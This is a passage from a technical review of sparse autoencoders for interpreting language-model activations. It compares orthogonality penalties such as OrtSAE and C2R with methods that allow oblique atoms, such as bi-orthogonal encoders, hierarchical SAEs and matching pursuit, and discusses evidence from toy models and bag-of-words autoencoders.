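The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. Allowing negative coefficients helped most. With non-negative codes, an SAE often needs two opposite atoms, which are as far from orthogonal as possible, to represent both ends of one direction. The near-orthogonality term made the codes less stable on Pythia but more stable on the image model DINOv2 (from 0.52 to 0.59).

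The term did help when Nelson and colleagues kept the learned atoms but replaced the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm. The overlap on Pythia then rose from 0.40 to 0.47. It seems the atoms had become easier to tell apart but the SAE's simple encoder couldn't make use of this.

The multi-step encoder, which refines each code over five rounds, brought the overlap to 0.997 on synthetic data generated from 4,096 random atoms. SAEs can therefore find almost the same wide dictionary every time if such a dictionary generated the data. On Pythia, the same design had the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute this instability to optimisation. Another possible explanation is that the activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case there would be no single correct dictionary to recover from different seeds.

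### Factor analysers fitted to activations

A few researchers have fitted factor models to language-model activations directly. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers, which divides activation space into regions and gives each region its own small factor model. For an activation in region $k$,

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon, \qquad z_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

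Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, the columns of $W_k$ are its loadings, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise in each neuron. Tokens correspond to students and neurons to tests. The factors are uncorrelated, but there is no sparsity penalty on the loadings, so one of the two conditions behind the 2013 failure is missing.

Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million activations each from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten factors per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as films. In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre steered the model's output better than using SAE latents.

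Within a region, the axes are still arbitrary because the loadings in each $W_k$ can be rotated. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole ten-dimensional subspace as meaningful, rather than any single loading vector. Rotating the loadings doesn't change the region's centre, so their steering results don't require a choice of axes.

But they do label individual loadings. For each loading, they showed a language model the 12 contexts with the highest coordinates and the 12 with the lowest, and asked whether the pattern was semantic or syntactic. The model and the human annotators rarely chose "no pattern". Since the axes depend on the starting values and the course of training, another run could give different axes for the same subspace, perhaps with equally convincing labels. Interpretable loadings are therefore weak evidence that these particular axes are special. If the coordinates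 within a region are far from normally distributed, a rotation such as varimax could use the shape of their distribution to choose the axes.

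## The case for nearly orthogonal atoms

Researchers who favour nearly orthogonal atoms point out that overlapping atoms in ordinary SAEs are often duplicates or blends of each other. They also want to change one feature inside a network without disturbing the rest, which should be easier if its direction overlaps little with the others. Both arguments are about the angles between atoms and don't require the codes to be uncorrelated.

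### How sparsity makes atoms overlap

Suppose a network represents a border collie as the sum of a "dog" direction and an orthogonal direction for what distinguishes border collies from other dogs, each with strength 1. An SAE with one atom for each direction needs two active latents for a border collie, with coefficients that sum to 2. If the second atom instead represents the whole border collie, halfway between the two directions, the SAE needs only one latent, with a coefficient of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation exactly, so an L1 penalty and a TopK limit both favour the second. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *C2R* for a general case with two latents. In the second dictionary, the "dog" latent no longer fires for border collies, which is feature absorption, and the two atoms have a cosine of 0.71 even though the network's directions are orthogonal.

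Sparsity also encourages feature composition, in which an SAE merges independent features. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE learns a latent for "red square" because it can then represent a red square with one latent instead of two. If "red" and "square" are orthogonal and equally strong, the merged atom has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already argued that the L1 penalty may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) attributes to Till (2024) the related argument that a dense vector can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, so an SAE that doesn't keep its atoms nearly orthogonal may miss the true features.

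There is some evidence that trained SAEs do learn blends. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained "meta-SAEs" on the atoms of another SAE. They found that many atoms decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE, often in interpretable ways.

This is the reverse of Hirose and Yamamoto's problem, in which the model excluded the true, correlated factors. In the border collie example, the SAE can have any angle between its atoms, and the sparsity constraint produces an overlap that the network's directions don't have. Oblique rotation produced the same kind of error when it gave a correlation between two uncorrelated abilities.

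### OrtSAE

Korznikov and colleagues' OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with an extra term in its loss. For $N$ atoms, the term is

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\; j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2.$$

For each atom, OrtSAE takes the highest cosine with any other atom in the same chunk $C(i)$ and squares it. Comparing every pair among 65,536 atoms would take about 2.1 billion cosines per training step. OrtSAE cuts this to an eighth by shuffling the atoms at each step and splitting them into eight chunks of 8,192. A larger dictionary gets more chunks of the same size, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than its square. Two very similar atoms still land in the same chunk about once every eight steps.

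Korznikov and colleagues found that computing the penalty only on every fifth step, with five times the weight, worked about as well as computing it on every step. Training then took 361 minutes, compared with 325 for a plain BatchTopK SAE. With 64 smaller chunks, training took 340 minutes, but the average cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour was about 0.20, compared with 0.10 for four chunks.

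The formula takes the maximum over signed cosines, so it does not penalize a pair of opposite atoms. This suits SAEs with non-negative codes, which often need such pairs.

Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE had 65% less absorption than BatchTopK and 15% less composition. They then repeated the comparison on layer 20 of two models, again at an L0 of 70:

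| Model and SAE | Variance explained | Mean cosine to nearest atom | Composition | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
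| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

Composition is the share of the variation among atoms that a meta-SAE can explain using about four of its own latents per atom. I would not give this column much weight. Nearly orthogonal vectors are hard to build from a few shared parts, whatever the vectors represent, so the penalty lowers the score almost by construction.

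Absorption is a better test because it depends on when latents fire, for example whether a "starts with E" latent fails to fire on "elephant". OrtSAE reduced absorption by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama, and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. Spurious correlation removal is also informative because it tests whether switching off a few latents can remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from one that predicts professions. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK on this test for both models.

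The Matryoshka SAE complicates the case for an angle penalty. It trains nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input at several levels of detail, and its loss has no term for angles. Its atoms overlap more than OrtSAE's, but it has much less absorption and removes spurious correlations better. On this evidence, reducing overlap is neither the only way to reduce absorption nor the most effective one. OrtSAE's advantage is better reconstruction, especially on Llama.

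Individual latents show what the penalty does. Korznikov and colleagues found a BatchTopK latent that fires only on the word "Queen" and whose atom is close to a weighted sum of two OrtSAE atoms, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. A "jaw" atom similarly splits into atoms for the word "jaw", for mouths, and for the letters "aw". The "aw" atom might be a real spelling feature or just a convenient direction for reconstructing the word. Korznikov and colleagues picked these examples from atoms that OrtSAE atoms could reproduce with a cosine above 0.95, so we can't tell how typical they are.

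They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's atoms had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's atoms had none in OrtSAE's. An atom counted as unique if all its cosines with the other dictionary were below 0.2. Some of the 9% may not be features. When Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 4.61% of the latents never fired, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK. A dead latent pointing in a random direction would easily count as unique, so if the count included dead latents, they could account for a good part of the 9%.

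### Changing one feature at a time

*Superposition Without Interference?* starts from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one part of a system should not change how the other parts work. In its model, a network reads feature $k$ by taking the inner product of the activation with $d_k$. Adding an amount $\delta$ of feature $j$ then shifts the reading of every other feature $k$ by $\delta\langle d_k, d_j\rangle$. If the atoms for "December" and "Christmas" have a cosine of 0.6, adding one unit of December raises the reading of Christmas by 0.6.

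The study proves an upper bound on the resulting error in the network's output. Averaged over features, the part of the bound due to the intervention is proportional to

$$\delta^2 (N-1)\,\mu(D),$$

where $\mu(D)$ is the mean squared cosine between different atoms. Less overlap gives a lower bound on the damage, in the sense that the guarantee gets tighter, but in a wide dictionary it can't get very tight. For 65,536 atoms in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, $(N-1)\mu(D)$ is at least 27 even for a perfect arrangement of the atoms. Thousands of tiny spillovers add up to more than the intended change. A real encoder ignores most of them, because each is too small to activate a latent, but the readout in the theorem has no threshold. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer less overlap, but only experiments can show whether an intervention stays isolated.

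The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on mathematical word problems, adding a penalty on the squared entries of the Gram matrix. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms per step. They then froze the atoms, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned the language model around it. The later layers received only the SAE's output, and the SAE used 20 latents at a time.

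They found 12 latents for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about male characters. In each of 3,960 trials, they turned off the latent for the name in the problem and added the atom for another name. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and solved about as many problems either way. In a problem about writing letters, they also replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums. The model wrote about Aquaman instead, and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

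The side effects improved less clearly. One measure is how much of the original wording survives the swap, and another is how far the mix of active latents changes:

| Penalty weight | Original wording kept (higher is better) | Change in active latents (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The two weaker penalties made both measures worse, and the strongest improved them only slightly. If overlap between atoms were the main cause of side effects, we would expect both to improve more steadily as the penalty increased. The test was also fairly easy, as *Superposition Without Interference?* acknowledges, because the character's name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

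The researchers also changed the language model itself. Their result shows that a network can learn to work with nearly orthogonal atoms, which may be enough for someone who wants a controllable network, but it doesn't show that the original network's features were nearly orthogonal.

For unmodified networks, the evidence is mixed. OrtSAE is better at removing spurious correlations, which supports the argument about interventions. But Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE did no better than BatchTopK on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests this argument more directly. RAVEL involves changing one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, and checking that its other attributes stay the same.

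### Letting the encoder remove the overlap

The spillover calculation assumes that each feature is read along its own atom, but an SAE's encoder can use other directions. Take the atoms $(1, 0)$ for December and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Christmas. The encoder directions $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ read both features correctly. A unit of Christmas adds 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 to the reading of December, and a unit of December adds nothing to the reading of Christmas. The oblique rotation used these same numbers to remove the false loadings from the six tests. The encoder directions and the atoms are bi-orthogonal, which means that each encoder direction is orthogonal to the other feature's atom, even though the atoms are only 53° apart.

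Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, penalise departures from this condition. With encoder directions as the rows of $E$ and $N$ atoms as the columns of $D$, their penalty is

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \frac{\|ED - \mathrm{diag}(ED)\|_F}{N^2 - N},$$

where the numerator is the square root of the sum of squared off-diagonal entries. If the penalty were zero, one could pass the SAE's output through its encoder again, and whether one latent had been active the first time would not affect the reading of any other.

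Bi-orthogonality permits oblique atoms, but it greatly amplifies noise when they are very close. The encoder directions for December and Christmas have length 1.25, so they amplify noise in the activations by a quarter. For two atoms with a cosine of 0.95, the length would be 3.2. So there is still a practical reason to avoid near-duplicates, but hardly any reason to reduce a cosine of 0.2 to zero.

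Muchane and colleagues use the penalty in a hierarchical SAE. Its top level has atoms for general concepts such as "dog", and each of these has a small SAE for special cases such as "corgi". A special case can be active only when its general concept is, so the design discourages absorption without constraining the angles between atoms. The penalty applies only to the top level, where it is meant to prevent several atoms from representing the same concept. Muchane and colleagues say they are unsure whether it works, because they have no good way to measure such duplication, but they found that it greatly reduced the number of atoms that were never used.

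*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adopts a weaker requirement in its proposed SAE, which is based on matching pursuit. This older algorithm picks one atom, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and picks the next atom to explain what remains. The aim is to limit interference between levels of a hierarchy while tolerating it within a level. The paper calls the resulting atoms conditionally orthogonal, and the dictionary as a whole can still be oblique.

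### Orthogonal in a different inner product

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, object to measuring ordinary angles. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 3 and let the next part of the network divide it by 3 again. The network computes the same outputs, but the Christmas direction is now $(0.6, 2.4)$, and its angle with December has grown from 53° to 76°. More generally, any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves the network's behaviour unchanged if the next part of the network undoes it, but it can change the angles. Real architectures have somewhat less freedom, because many contain layers that normalise an activation by its ordinary length, but the objection is still serious for anyone who treats a right angle as a property of two concepts.

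Their alternative, the atomic inner product, takes its geometry from the dictionary:

$$\langle d_i, d_j \rangle_S = d_i^T S\, d_j, \qquad S = (DD^T)^{-1}.$$

For December and Christmas,

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ -0.75 & 2.125 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the inner product of the two atoms is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. They are orthogonal in this metric, although their ordinary cosine is 0.6. The calculation is the same as in the encoder example, because the rows of $D^T S$ are the bi-orthogonal encoder directions. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of this framework, reports that the encoders of trained SAEs do converge towards $D^T S$.

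If there are as many atoms as dimensions, every dictionary of linearly independent atoms is exactly orthogonal in its own atomic inner product. This is true of both the true December and Christmas atoms and the orthogonal pair that gives false codes. Orthogonality in the atomic inner product therefore doesn't distinguish the two pairs, so it can't replace either the sparsity constraint or the evidence about which codes are right. But a requirement that atoms be orthogonal is incomplete unless it specifies the inner product.

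In a wider dictionary the atoms can't all be orthogonal in any inner product, and Hu and colleagues require only that their overlaps be small. They use a classical condition for unique codes, which says that if at most $K$ atoms are active at once, the largest cosine $\mu$ must satisfy

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

To see where this comes from, suppose $K$ atoms are active with strength 1 and an encoder reads each atom by its inner product with the activation. Interference can raise the reading of an inactive atom to at most $K\mu$ and lower the reading of an active one to no less than $1-(K-1)\mu$. If the condition holds, a threshold between these two values separates the active atoms from the inactive ones. This is a good practical argument for small overlaps, since they let even a one-step encoder find the right latents.

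Few SAEs could meet the condition, however. Hu and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have about 221,000 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. However that many directions are arranged, their root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.021, so the condition can't hold for more than 24 active atoms. For their TopK SAEs with 50 active atoms, every cosine would have to be below 0.0101.

They therefore measure how nearly a dictionary meets the condition with a stability score, the largest share $q$ for which the condition holds after replacing $\mu$ and $K$ with their $q$-quantiles. On Gemma-2-2B, averaged over six layers, the TopK SAEs score 39%. BiJumpReLU, which allows coefficients of either sign and learns a threshold for each, scores 99.8%. Across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE, more stable dictionaries tended to have latents with more consistent meanings (rank correlation 0.71).

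The stability score probably depends more on the number of active latents than on the atoms. If all atoms have the same length in the atomic inner product, their root-mean-square cosine equals the theoretical minimum for any dictionary. If the cosines are normally distributed with that spread, about 37% would be below 0.0101, close to the 39% reported for TopK. With 20 active latents, the same calculation gives 78%, and the reported score is 85%. The theorem also requires every pair to meet the condition, and even at a score of 99.8%, a typical atom still has several hundred neighbours that are too close.

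### How far a soft penalty distorts the codes

The main objection to orthogonality penalties is that they give false codes if the network's directions are oblique, as the orthogonal dictionary did for December and Christmas. A soft penalty, which pushes atoms toward 90° without forcing them to reach it, causes a smaller error of the same kind.

Suppose the true directions for December and Christmas are an angle $\theta$ apart. The SAE has the correct December atom, but the penalty has pushed its Christmas atom out to an angle $\varphi$ from December. To reconstruct one unit of Christmas exactly, it needs the coefficients

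$$\left(\frac{\sin(\varphi - \theta)}{\sin\varphi},\; \frac{\sin\theta}{\sin\varphi}\right)$$

on its December and Christmas atoms. For $\theta$ = 53.1°, a cosine of 0.6, the results are:

| Angle between learned atoms | False coefficient on December | Coefficient on Christmas |
|---|---|---|
| 53.1° | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 70° | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| 80° | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 90° | 0.60 | 0.80 |

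The error grows gradually, and it is zero if the true directions are already orthogonal. A soft penalty is therefore much safer than fixing $\Phi$ at the identity.

In the SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the mean cosine between an atom and its nearest neighbour was 0.354 under BatchTopK and 0.112 under OrtSAE, or angles of about 69° and 84°. By the same formula, moving the atoms to 84° would produce a false coefficient of about 0.25 if the network's directions really were 69° apart. If the overlap came entirely from absorption and composition, the same move would correct an error. We can't tell which happened from the small loss in explained variance, because in both cases the more orthogonal dictionary needs extra latents for some inputs and so should reconstruct slightly worse at a fixed L0.

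Defenders of the penalty can argue that it mostly affects very similar atoms. OrtSAE penalizes the squared cosine between each atom and its nearest neighbour in the same chunk, so a pair with a cosine of 0.6 contributes 36 times as much as a pair with a cosine of 0.1, and mildly oblique features should hardly move. But if the features for December and Christmas really have a cosine of 0.6, they are penalized as strongly as a pair whose similarity is spurious. The defence therefore works only if genuine features are seldom that similar, and there is evidence from some networks that co-occurring features can be that similar.

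### Taking activations into account

Jin and colleagues criticise OrtSAE for penalising atoms without regard to how the latents behave. Absorption means that latents fire at the wrong times, so a penalty on the atoms addresses it only indirectly. A uniform penalty may also push the atoms of rare or new latents away from good directions before those atoms have settled.

Their method, C2R, starts from a measure that rewards consistent use of latents. Suppose a concept is present with strength 1 on four inputs. If one latent represents it every time, the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients is 2. If two latents handle two inputs each, the total is 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83. An L1 penalty would charge 4 in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the single latent. C2R charges for the split, but only between latents with similar atoms:

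$$L_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0, \cos(d_i, d_{j})\big)^2 \left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j}\|_2\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the nearest neighbour of $d_i$, and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s coefficients over a batch of inputs. Training can lower this loss by merging the activity of two similar latents or by moving their atoms apart. The penalty has to be restricted to similar atoms, because reconstruction got much worse when Jin and colleagues penalised neighbours regardless of their cosine similarity.

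They compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The cosines and absorption rates are averages over five random seeds at an L0 of 100:

| SAE | Mean cosine to nearest atom | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.035 | 0.06% |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 4.61% |
| C2R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.90% |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.117 | 0.10% |

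This test by a different group confirms OrtSAE's main result, with 57% less absorption than BatchTopK. C2R had even less absorption than OrtSAE. That difference is within the margin of error here, but C2R also had less absorption on Llama-3-8B, on Qwen3-8B and with other training data. The lower rate of dead latents supports the criticism of uniform penalties. Matryoshka again had the least absorption and slightly worse reconstruction.

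C2R protects rare latents less than its design suggests. The weight on a pair is the sum of both latents' activity, so it is small only if both are rare. A rare latent whose nearest neighbour is common, such as "border collie" next to "dog", is still pushed strongly away from it. The method also still uses the cosine to identify redundant latents. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

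## The case for atoms at any angle

Pushing moderately aligned atoms apart is a mistake if the network places related features at oblique angles. Most evidence that networks do this comes from small models, where researchers choose the features and so know them exactly. A dictionary with oblique atoms also needs an encoder that can tell those atoms apart, and the usual SAE encoder is not well suited to this.

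### Co-occurring features in the 2022 toy models

Elhage and colleagues studied features with correlated codes in 2022. They linked features into sets whose members were present or absent together, although their strengths varied independently. Given two linked pairs and two dimensions, the network put the two features of each pair at right angles. With three linked pairs there was no room for that, so the six directions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair 60° apart.

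The result also depended on how common the features were. The hexagon appeared when each feature was present on up to about 5% of inputs. As the features became more common, the pairs merged one by one, each into a single direction, its principal component $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. At about 25%, all three pairs had merged. For each merged pair, the network stored only the sum of the two features' strengths, so no dictionary could have recovered the features separately.

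On the whole, these results favour nearly orthogonal atoms. Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with ten dimensions on two sets of ten correlated features. Within each set the directions were nearly orthogonal, and almost all the overlap was between features from different sets. They suggested that features that are active together might often be free of superposition. On this account, co-occurring features get oblique directions only when the network has too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal.

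### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues argue that this account depends on unrealistic data. In the 2022 experiments, each feature was linked to one or a few others, with no broader pattern that a network could use to compress many features at once. In real text, a topic such as winter sports or chemistry makes dozens of related words more likely, and a moderate number of such patterns accounts for much of the variation in which words appear.

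Their autoencoder stores a list of features $f$ as $Wf$, in a layer with $m$ dimensions, and decodes it with the same weights. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its reconstruction is

$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j + b_i\Big).$$

The first term is the signal from the feature itself, and the sum is the interference from all the other features. If the features are sparse and unrelated, the interference is noise. The network then needs $\|w_i\|^2$ close to 1 to preserve the signal, small inner products to limit the noise, and a negative bias $b_i$ so that the ReLU removes the remaining noise.

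Now suppose the features vary together so closely that their covariance matrix has rank $m$ or less. Every input, measured from the average, then lies in an $m$-dimensional subspace. Without the ReLU, the best autoencoder projects the input onto that subspace and reconstructs it perfectly. The interference must therefore supply exactly what the signal lacks:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle f_j = (1 - \|w_i\|^2)\, f_i.$$

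In an idealised example, the twelve months rise and fall smoothly with the season, so the amount of month $j$ is $\cos(\theta - \varphi_j)$, where $\theta$ is the time of year and the angles $\varphi_j$ are 30° apart. Two dimensions are enough to represent all twelve. The months' directions form a circle, each with a squared length of 1/6. When the network reconstructs December, one sixth of the value comes from December itself and five sixths from the other months. The directions of neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, but this overlap does not harm the reconstruction.

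Real words are either present or absent, so their covariance is never this simple. Some of their variance always lies outside the subspace, and it can cause the network to output words that are absent. A negative bias and a ReLU can remove many of these errors, so a network can benefit from helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why training might lead to this solution. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the network filters out interference, each feature it represents needs a direction of about unit length, so the sum is about $d$, the number of features. If it projects onto an $m$-dimensional subspace, the sum is exactly $m$. In the months example, the sum is 2 instead of 12. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, it would be 200 instead of up to 10,000, although the projection loses everything outside its 200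 dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours oblique directions most when the layer is narrow and the features have strong common patterns.

They first tested this on twelve artificial features with a circular pattern of co-occurrence, keeping the pattern fixed while varying the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, as a purely linear one would. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs of opposite directions and used the ReLU to filter out the interference. With twelve, each feature had its own direction, orthogonal to the others.

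### Ten thousand words

The main experiments use passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each passage covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and is represented by which of 10,000 common words occur in it. This representation, called a bag of words, ignores the order of the words and how often each occurs.

In a layer with 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, personal names and sports. The science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, as expected from the argument about squared weights. They judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps, which can exaggerate grouping, but three mapping methods gave similar pictures.

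The circle of months appeared in these networks too. Although no two months had orthogonal directions, a linear decoder could explain 98% of the variance in which months were present. A flat circle could not hold that much information about twelve words that occur partly independently, so the directions must also differ in other dimensions. In a three-dimensional view, the circle ripples up and down.

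The network can rely heavily on context to reconstruct a word. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network reconstructs it at 0.2 instead of 1, but in 81% of the real passages that contain it, words such as "December" and "day" bring the reconstruction closer to 1. The effect is stronger for "Beatles" and the band members' surnames, which the network can hardly reconstruct alone. In real passages, its reconstructions explain more than half of their variance. If the related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias usually keeps the network from reconstructing "Beatles" by mistake.

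Not every word works this way. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. A linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinear one. The other 5,400 or so presumably failed both tests. Most of the recoverable words therefore depended on filtering, which works best when overlaps are small. Frequency also matters, because as the layer gets wider, the months move towards right angles before the rarer Roman numerals do.

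### From co-occurrence to angle

Training can therefore make directions oblique when their codes are correlated. The size of this effect depends on the layer's width, the weight decay and the pattern of co-occurrence. If this also happens in language models, an orthogonality penalty falls most heavily on the pairs of features whose overlap allows smaller weights and improves reconstruction.

A good dictionary doesn't necessarily need one oblique atom for every related word. The network hardly stores "Beatles" apart from its context, so a single atom for the band might describe the activations better than separate atoms for the band's name and each surname. Prieto and colleagues found that words with less than 30% of their variance explained still form sensible clusters, so a word's direction can be close to those of related words even when the network has stored little about the word itself.

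Circles and maps can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another, using 1,000 cities and no repeated pairs. The network learned to represent the cities' coordinates along two directions in its city vectors. Keeping only these two directions lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing only them lowered it to 22.4%. The network computes with two coordinates, though a dictionary with an oblique atom for each city might look convincing. A cluster of oblique atoms may therefore mean that the dictionary has split one or two continuous quantities into many pieces.

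The word experiments also differ from language models in ways that probably matter. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and is trained only to reconstruct which words occurred. Samples of 20 paragraphs make common patterns stronger than shorter samples would. A linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output when the samples covered more text.

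Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions, but they trained it to list the words that had appeared so far, which is closer to the bag-of-words task than to predicting the next word. They also found clusters and a circle of weekdays with a different collection of web text. Large language models are usually trained with weight decay, so similar effects are plausible in them, but these experiments don't show how many of a large model's features are strongly oblique.

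### Why the encoder matters

A dictionary with the right oblique atoms is of little use if the SAE can't find the right codes. A standard encoder takes one inner product per latent and then applies a ReLU, a threshold or a TopK rule. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that theory guarantees correct codes from one such step only if the largest cosine between atoms is small. They conclude that ordinary SAEs implicitly favour nearly orthogonal dictionaries, even without a penalty on angles.

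According to the survey by Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can recover every combination of $K$ active features needs a layer whose width is nearly quadratic in $K$, while a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs only a width proportional to $K$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The familiar condition that all cosines be below $1/(2K-1)$ gives a rough idea of the difference. Random directions in $m$ dimensions typically have cosines of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so at $K = 50$ even a typical pair would need about 10,000 dimensions to meet the condition.

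*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) requires only that the Gram matrix be close to diagonal for the features that are active together. That is enough to estimate their strengths once the encoder has identified them. But in identifying them, the encoder can wrongly select an inactive atom that is close to an active one.

Separate encoder directions can completely cancel the overlap between the December and Christmas atoms. But in a dictionary with thousands more atoms than dimensions, no encoder direction can be orthogonal to every other atom, so some interference remains.

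### Matching pursuit, step by step

Matching pursuit chooses its atoms one at a time. At each step, the SAE version computes each atom's inner product with the residual, the part of the activation not yet explained. It chooses the atom with the largest inner product, adds that inner product to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom, scaled by the inner product, from the residual. The atoms also serve as encoder directions, so the SAE has about half as many parameters as a standard one.

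Let the dictionary contain December at $(1, 0, 0)$, Christmas at $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and snow at $(0, 0, 1)$. The first input below contains 0.9 of December and 0.4 of snow, and the second contains 0.9 of December and 0.8 of Christmas:

| Input | Step | December reading | Christmas reading | Snow reading | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December and snow | 1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 | December, 0.90 |
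| | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | Snow, 0.40 |
| December and Christmas | 1 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 0 | December, 1.38 |
| | 2 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | Christmas, 0.51 |
| | 3 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | None |

On the first input, matching pursuit finds the correct code because it subtracts December first, which removes the false reading for Christmas. A TopK encoder that has the same encoder directions and keeps two latents would choose both from the first row of readings. It would choose December and Christmas, because Christmas has a higher reading than snow in that row.

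Matching pursuit does worse on the second input. Its first step gives December a coefficient of 1.38, which is December's own 0.9 plus 0.6 × 0.8 from Christmas. An orthogonal dictionary would give December the same coefficient, so matching pursuit makes almost the same error with the right atoms as an orthogonal dictionary makes with the wrong ones. Separate encoder directions that cancel the overlap would have recovered 0.9 and 0.8 in a single step.

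At the third step the encoder would have to lower December's coefficient, but it selects the largest reading, and the largest is zero. In a real dictionary some other atom would probably account for the remainder. The original matching pursuit algorithm selects the reading with the largest absolute value, so it would alternate between the two atoms, and their coefficients would approach 0.9 and 0.8. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant, refits all the chosen coefficients after every step and would have both correct after the second step.

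Matching pursuit therefore works best when close atoms are active on different inputs. Prieto and colleagues' argument is about features that are close *because* they are active on the same inputs. The simplest form of matching pursuit doesn't solve the problem their experiments raise, although the two are often cited together as reasons to allow oblique atoms. Costa and colleagues note that older theory does allow strong overlaps if they are confined to small groups of atoms.

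### Orthogonal between levels

*From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes matching pursuit for concepts that form a hierarchy. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of atom $i$, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

$$\langle d_i, d_j \rangle = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

The atoms for "corgi" and "poodle" may overlap, but each must be orthogonal to the atom for "dog", so the corgi atom can represent only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

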